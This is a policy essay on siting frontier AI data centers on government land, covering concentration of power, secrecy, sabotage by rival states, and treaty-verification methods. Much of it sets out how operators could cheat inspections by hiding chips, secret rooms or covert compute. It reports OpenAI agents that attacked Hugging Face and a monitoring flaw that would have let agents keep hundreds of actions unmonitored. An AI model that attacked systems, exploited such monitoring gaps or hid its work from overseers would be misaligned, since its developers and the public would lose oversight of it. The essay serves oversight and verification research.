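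Its authors suggest some safeguards. Other companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them, Congress could limit the project's legal powers, and the leading developer could be made to sell its rivals the weights of models that took a tenth as much effective compute to train. But they doubt that these rules would survive, since a powerful enough project could ignore them. Their best guess is that centralizing would be "probably net bad" because of this risk, though they call the overall question very uncertain.

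No group has used AI to take over a country, so the evidence here is mostly about governments' willingness to pressure AI companies. For example, the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic drop its restrictions on surveillance. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) describes another case, in which the US government used export controls in June 2026 to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5, the leading model at the time, over domestic cybersecurity concerns. Allied countries also lost access, although the decision wasn't about them.

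The Fable 5 shutdown did not require government land, so state hosting would add little to officials' power to take a model away from the public. Hosting matters more for the government's own access, because an agency with a copy on its own classified network could keep using a model after cutting off everyone else. The Pentagon already has several companies' models on such networks, though competing models remain on sale.

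Supporters of state control reasonably reply that the heads of a few AI companies are also a small, unelected group with exclusive control. Ackerman's case for confiscation starts from this worry. But confiscation would move the power to another small group unless Congress and the courts could see what that group was doing. Several companies with competing models, each watched by the government and by the others, look safer than either arrangement, provided the companies stay close enough in ability that none can dominate the rest.

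### Secrecy

Outside researchers find problems that developers miss or have reasons not to publicize. METR, for example, published its findings about the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. At a classified site, METR's staff would have needed clearances, and the government could have kept their findings secret.

At Savannah River, where the Energy Department now wants a private data center, the secrecy that protected weapons work also shielded the people responsible for safety from criticism. In 1988 congressional committees released a memo from DuPont, the company that ran the site's nuclear reactors, listing about 30 serious reactor incidents going back to 1957. Until then, few people besides the site's operators and overseers had known about most of them.

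AI may be more vulnerable to this problem than reactors were, because researchers understand it less well. Physicists in the 1950s could measure how close a reactor was to danger, but nobody has a comparably reliable test for whether a model will deceive its developers. It therefore helps to have many people trying different tests.

In 2026 President Trump signed an order under which companies can voluntarily give US officials up to 30 days to review a model before its public release, according to CoinGeek's *US taps Japan for $1B AI supremacy mission*. These reviews could miss the models that matter most here, because a developer that uses its best models for its own research, as the draft SL5 standard expects, could go a long time without releasing them.

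A state-secured site doesn't have to keep everything secret. The inspector general's public report on the Y-12 break-in was detailed but didn't reveal how to build a weapon. A state-hosted AI site could publicly report accidents, safety test results and the size of its training runs while protecting its weights and algorithms. Secret sites can also have inspectors independent of their operators, and private sites aren't always more open.

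### Rivals who see a weapons program

Hendrycks and his coauthors think any state bidding for dominance in AI should expect sabotage, because its rivals would be at its mercy if it succeeded, and everyone would be in danger if its builders lost control of the AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that a rival would begin with espionage and then move to covert sabotage, such as bribing an insider to alter the training data or corrupting a run so that the model performs poorly. Training runs are hard to predict even without interference, so the victim might blame bad luck. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants would come next, followed by missiles and finally wider hostilities. On this view, a desert compound would be a terrible place to train frontier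 models, because China could watch its construction by satellite and destroy it before it was finished.

Fortifying a frontier data center wouldn't end the threat from rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and push the project's cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. It would also be hard to cool and nearly impossible to expand. Rivals could still sabotage it during construction or threaten something else the country valued.

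They therefore want the major powers to agree not to fortify such sites, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses. They also recommend building large data centers far from cities and opening them to inspection. Remote federal land would meet the recommendation on distance. Dugway, in the Utah desert, would meet it much better than Fort Bliss, where the planned site is next to homes in El Paso.

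Hendrycks and his coauthors propose a security goal that conflicts with the SL5 standard. They say that security against the most capable states is implausible for AI companies. They also say that more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese citizens, and that removing them would drive talent abroad. They would rather protect model weights from terrorists and ideological insiders and accept that a superpower may steal some.

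*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if developers became very good at resisting hackers and other covert saboteurs, a worried rival could threaten them only with missiles, creating "a dangerously unstable situation". Better security at state-secured sites could therefore make war more likely by removing the options short of it. This is a good reason to combine strong security with some way of reassuring rivals, but not a reason to leave model weights easy to steal, since criminals can exploit the same weaknesses.

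*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats mutual sabotage as a possible default and cites past attacks on the nuclear programs of Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea. These attacks show that states will sabotage a weapons program they fear, but they are weaker evidence that sabotage works for long, because Iran went on enriching uranium and North Korea now has nuclear weapons. The paper also notes that a stable standoff requires each side to be able to see what the other is doing and stop it.

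The hard part with AI is telling what a data center is used for. A satellite can show its size and roughly how much power it uses, but a campus answering customers' questions looks much the same from above as one training a superintelligence. A rival might therefore attack the wrong site or miss the right one. It might also attack a site regardless of its use. Iran named Stargate UAE as a possible target although the project's backers mostly describe it as a place to run models, and the Ukrainian strikes on Yandex hit commercial data centers.

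Rivals could also respond by racing. Forethought's note points out that pooling America's chips in one project might lengthen its lead, giving it time to slow down later for safety. But China might pool its chips too, try harder to steal American models, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of new chips. A project that politicians had promoted as a way to beat China would also be hard to pause when pausing mattered most, so the lead might never be used for safety.

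Inviting some rivals to join the project is one way to give them less reason to attack it. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines whether governments should develop AGI together, though Forethought describes much of the series as unfinished work that it doesn't plan to continue. Hendrycks and his coauthors note that policymakers have shown less interest in an international project than in a national one.

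### How closely the leased sites of 2026 match

Private companies will own the data centers planned on federal land and sell the computing. The government won't own the model weights, choose the researchers or have sole use of the results. Several AI developers will keep competing with one another, so the arguments about a single government project mostly don't apply. The sites aren't secret either. The Energy Department holds press events at them, and Pike County published a draft of OpenAI's tax terms for comment.

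OpenAI's eight gigawatts at Portsmouth would power about four million accelerators on one campus, which would be visible from space and depend on a single gas plant. An attack or a long outage there could deprive OpenAI of more computing power than most of its competitors have. OpenAI could continue training at its other campuses, including one in Texas, but probably at a much smaller scale.

Official language makes the sites look more military than they are. A Chinese analyst cannot easily tell whether talk of a new Manhattan Project is advertising, especially when some of the land is at nuclear weapons sites and on Army bases. The military's planned section inside the Fort Bliss data center would make it even harder for outsiders to judge the building's purpose.

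A data center on federal land would resemble the compound much more closely if its developer adopted the SL5 draft's rules, because the developer would then concentrate its frontier training at one isolated campus and use its best models mainly for its own research. If the government also vetted the staff and had first use of the results, the site would resemble the compound in most of the ways that worry these authors, even though a private company still owned it.

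## Using state-hosted sites for training oversight and treaty verification

A rival government that could confirm what an American data center was doing would have less reason to race or to sabotage it. The largest training runs need hundreds of thousands of chips and as much electricity as a city, and both are hard to hide. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors must confirm that a data center did the work its operator declared and no other large jobs, and that there are no undeclared data centers.

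Putting data centers on government land helps domestic oversight more than treaty verification. An American regulator could rely on Energy Department staff who already work at Savannah River or Paducah, but a Chinese inspector could not, because those staff work for the government being inspected.

### Declaring sites and counting chips

Each government would begin by listing its large data centers, with the location, power supply and number of accelerators at each. Agencies already disclose most of this for the leased federal sites when they publish environmental reviews and announce tenants. But an agreement would also have to cover private campuses, where most frontier training takes place.

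Inspectors would then compare the chips with the list, probably by checking serial numbers on a random sample of servers. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes several ways to cheat. An operator could put extra chips among the declared ones, build a secret room, or move chips around during the visit. Cameras and searches of outgoing vehicles make it harder to move chips. To detect secret rooms, the paper borrows a practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors compare a nuclear plant with its design drawings and visit during construction.

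A government that leases out the site could make training oversight and treaty verification easier by requiring the building's drawings as a condition of the lease, letting inspectors in before the walls are closed, and recording every truck that passes the gate.

### What a power meter shows

Several proposals would put a trusted meter on each data center. But a meter records energy, and the energy that an accelerator uses per operation isn't fixed. It depends on the length of the numbers, where the chip stores them, the voltage and even the values it multiplies. A developer could do its declared work in the cheapest way and spend the energy it saved on a secret run. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, work out the most it could hide:

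hidden operations = (range of possible energy per declared operation × declared operations + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ energy per hidden operation

Suppose an honest run could use from 1.0 to 1.2 units of energy per operation, and hidden work uses 1.0. Ignoring overhead such as cooling, the developer could hide a fifth as much computing as it declares, provided its chips have enough spare time.

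On Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the chip's full capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use shorter numbers, which the chip processes faster. Real hardware may not reach this worst case, but researchers constructed a cheating schedule that could hide at least 41 percent. The worst case fell to 5.9 percent under the tightest restrictions, which included letting inspectors re-run the declared work under known operating conditions. All these figures assume a perfect power meter.

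A state host can prevent the operator from tampering with the power meters, but this does not stop the state from tampering with them itself. At Paducah, inspectors could also compare the readings with the records of the cooperative that sells the power. A campus with its own power plant has no such outside record.

### How fast a large site passes a threshold

How often inspectors need to check depends on how fast a site computes. A one-gigawatt site could run 500,000 accelerators at two kilowatts each. If each can do 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and training achieves 35 percent of that, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data, the site performs 7 × 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 6 × 10²⁵ a day. In about 40 hours it would pass 10²⁶ operations, the level at which a 2023 US order (since revoked) required developers to report a training run.

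Those chip figures are close to Nvidia's B200, which does about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on eight-bit numbers. At that speed the site needs 35 hours. The B200 does half as many operations on 16-bit numbers, so the same site would need 70 hours. An agreement would therefore have to specify which operations count. Chips that did twice as much work per kilowatt would halve all these times.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. Four would cap training computation, at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The table uses the assumptions in the example, and its eight-gigawatt column matches the computing capacity that OpenAI plans to lease in Ohio.

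| Threshold (operations) | 1 GW site | 5 percent of the 1 GW site | 8 GW site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 24 minutes | 8 hours | 3 minutes |
| 10²⁵ | 4 hours | 3 days | 30 minutes |
| 10²⁶ | 40 hours | 33 days | 5 hours |
| 10²⁷ | 17 days | 11 months | 2 days |

Monthly visits would be far too infrequent for most of these cases. Inspectors would need instruments that record continuously, and would visit mainly to check that nobody had tampered with them. The instruments would also have to be precise, because hidden work limited to 5.9 percent of the site's peak capacity could still reach 10²⁶ operations in about ten days.

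How often inspectors should check also depends on the rule. If an agreement bans training above a threshold, finding a violation a week later is too late, because the developer has the model and may have copied it. If the agreement only requires safety tests before release, a later check may be good enough, as long as the weights haven't left the site. Officials who work at a state-hosted site could respond within hours in either case, but they would need instruments to detect a violation, because they can't tell what a server rack is computing by looking at it.

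### Checking what the chips compute

The most direct check is to repeat part of the training. The developer saves checkpoints and gives the inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each one, so that it can't alter them later unnoticed. The inspectors choose random stretches of training, rerun each one on their own chips from its starting checkpoint, and see whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. *OVIG* (2026) describes a protocol of this kind for training done by outside providers. If a developer had faked 5 percent of the stretches, rerunning 59 random ones would catch it about 95 percent of the time.

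Inspectors would have far fewer chips than the developer, so the length of each stretch of training they repeat matters. With 5,000 chips against the site's 500,000, they would need about 100 hours to repeat one hour of training and eight months to repeat 59 one-hour stretches. Repeating 59 one-minute stretches would take only four days, but the developer would have to save a checkpoint every minute. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, those checkpoints would total about 260 petabytes over a 90-day run, compared with four petabytes for hourly checkpoints.

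Successfully re-running a declared training run is evidence that it happened, but doesn't rule out a second, secret run at the same site. To check for one, inspectors would still need power readings or a record of the data moving through the cluster.

Baker and colleagues describe how accelerators' existing security features, which can certify what code ran, could produce a signed record of every large job. The UK's AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. However, chipmakers designed them to protect cloud customers, and a treaty needs features that can withstand tampering by a government that physically holds the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls that gap "substantial" but says it "is narrowing". Baker and colleagues note that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions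 of this technology. Manufacturers generally can't repair a hardware flaw after sale, and replacing four million of Nvidia's older H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Inspectors could instead put their equipment on the cables that connect a cluster to the outside. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a tap on every such cable that records a fingerprint of all the data passing through. An inspector could later demand the original data for checking, which would make it very hard to send out the results of a secret run unnoticed. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

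Five of the eight proposals would also limit the speed of the links between clusters. Clusters with only slow links between them can serve customers but are hard to combine into one larger training run. Developers are learning to train with less communication, though, which makes these limits less effective.

| Method | Readiness in late 2026 | What a state host could add |
|---|---|---|
| Records from the chips | Basic features on sale; none proven against a government | Control over who can touch the chips |
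| Taps on outside cables | Design published; no working device apparent | A guarded point where the cables leave |
| Taps between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Little |
| Power sensors | Meters exist, but the results are imprecise | Protected meters and utility records |
| Re-running samples | Research protocols; faked results are still a problem | Space for the inspectors' own chips |
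| Slow links between clusters | Simple to install | Inspection of new cables |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Ready now; reliability unclear | Staff lists |

The last row needs no new technology, because hundreds of people work on a frontier model and any of them might talk. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. Staff at a state site could be less willing to talk, since those with security clearances have more to lose by speaking to a foreign inspector. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Controlled, well-documented sites would help most with these inspections.

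### Looking for undeclared sites

State hosting does almost nothing to reveal a secret data center somewhere else. Koopmanschap and Barten think detecting secret data centers is the part of verification most likely to fail as developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing. Satellites can reliably pick out data centers that draw more than about ten megawatts, mostly by their cooling equipment. Ten megawatts can run about 10,000 H100s or the equivalent in other chips. At one megawatt the cooling looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and at 100 kilowatts the data center fits in a shipping container. The ten-megawatt figure rests on a single study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

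An operator that tried to hide could do so at a larger scale. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A site at the top of that range would have a tenth the capacity of the one-gigawatt example and would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 17 days.

Tracking chips from the factory looks more promising, because only a few companies make the advanced memory and packaging that AI accelerators need. Chips already sold are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

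A government could make secret sites easier to spot by requiring all frontier training to take place at hosted sites, because any other large cluster would then be suspect. None of the American programs requires this.

### Inspectors at weapons sites

A foreign inspector at the planned Savannah River data center would enter part of the US nuclear weapons complex and a building that contains a company's most valuable secrets. The usual answer is managed access, in which the host lets inspectors confirm agreed facts while hiding everything else. Hosts can escort inspectors, cover equipment, fix the route and approve the instruments in advance. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors have worked with constant escorts for decades.

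The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles offers a precedent. For 13 years, American inspectors were stationed outside a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors watched a plant in Utah. They checked departing vehicles big enough to carry a banned missile, but couldn't tour the factories. At Votkinsk, inspectors also used X-ray equipment to tell a permitted missile from a banned one that looked much like it.

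Inspectors can check for missiles at a site's gate because missiles are too big to smuggle out. A model's weights fit on a pocket drive, so watching the trucks at a data center would reveal little, and the nearest equivalent to a gate check is a tap on the outgoing cables. For more sensitive checks, Baker and colleagues suggest a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers that both sides help to secure. The inspectors supply and guard the chips, and the developer controls what leaves the building. The inspectors could then test a model and learn little more than whether it passed.

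Managed access works badly if part of a data center is off limits. In the one-gigawatt example, a closed military section with 5 percent of the chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month. Separate power meters and a slow, monitored link would reduce the risk, but a foreign government would probably want the military's computers at another site.

The most secure plot may therefore be the wrong one for treaty verification. A data center deep inside a weapons site is protected by the outer perimeter, but every inspection there would have to be negotiated with the weapons program. An outlying plot with its own gate, more like those offered at Oak Ridge, would be easier to open to foreign inspectors.

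### Outside evaluators at AI companies

Domestic oversight doesn't have to wait for a treaty, and developers began to let outsiders in during 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give employee-like access to embedded evaluators, who are outside researchers working inside a company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same.

METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI risks, had already tried a limited version at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI's devices, much like managed access in arms control. They found several flaws, including one that AI agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its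 live safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report and had the right to redact the broad summary released to the public.

Both companies have since gone further. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has argued against such ties. In October, Anthropic also gave METR employee-level access. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*.

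On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. It plans two public reports, from which OpenAI can remove confidential information but not findings it merely dislikes. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi approves of the choice of evaluators but argues that the access falls short of what Altman promised.

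The main dispute is over what evaluators can publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over this as recently as October 5. Anthropic said this didn't describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve whole reports. The underlying problem is that the details needed to judge a model's risk are often trade secrets. Treaty inspectors would face the same problem with less cooperative hosts.

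Better access won't settle every question about a model. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to know whether test results hold outside the settings tested.

A government landlord could make these voluntary arrangements binding by writing them into a lease, as the revoked January 2025 order would have done with its evaluation agreement. The lease would have to cover the developer's staff and records wherever they are, because most of what evaluators want to see is in offices and code repositories.

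### The White House accord and the US-China dialogue

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, and to have an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee check that the controls work. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the agreement doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. OpenAI says its November agreements with evaluators fulfil its commitments.

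The accord relies on auditors that companies choose and pay themselves. The Super Intelligence Force, an interagency group that Trump announced on October 4, may propose something stronger. Its report is due within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

The United States and China agreed at a summit in late September to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The White House expected the next exchange by November, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). On November 12,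 EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still in development. Neither government appears to have announced that the November round took place.

These plans don't involve declaring or inspecting data centers. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that even the alert channel would first require each country to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's modest results might be close to the most that current relations allow. An agreement with inspectors at Savannah River is therefore a distant prospect, though a domestic reporting system would be a useful start on the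 records it would need.

### Sites that several countries run together

Countries could also train powerful models at a joint facility, with each country's own people inside. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a multinational consortium with the exclusive right to develop the most advanced AI, whose members would ban such work everywhere else. A joint facility would simplify inspection, but to enforce the ban governments would still need to search for secret sites, which is the hardest part of verification.

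Whoever owns the land would have an advantage over the other members. To limit this, CERN, the European physics laboratory on the border between France and Switzerland, has agreements that require the host countries' officials to get its consent before entering. By contrast, the terms at Oak Ridge would have let American officials enter a tenant's property at any time in an emergency. Agreements like CERN's are enough for a physics laboratory, but a host might break one if it thought a finished model would give it a decisive advantage.

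The partners could try to make seizing the building less useful. Some proposals would divide control of a training run cryptographically, so that no single government could start it alone. This would depend on security features in the chips, which a host that holds the hardware might eventually defeat. Divided control also wouldn't protect a model the partners had already trained.

A shared trusted cluster is a more realistic first project. It would need perhaps a few thousand accelerators, and no country would have to give up its own AI program to take part. It could run agreed tests on each side's models and rerun samples of their training. A small government-owned site in a third country might suit both sides, if the host accepted that its officials would need permission to enter.
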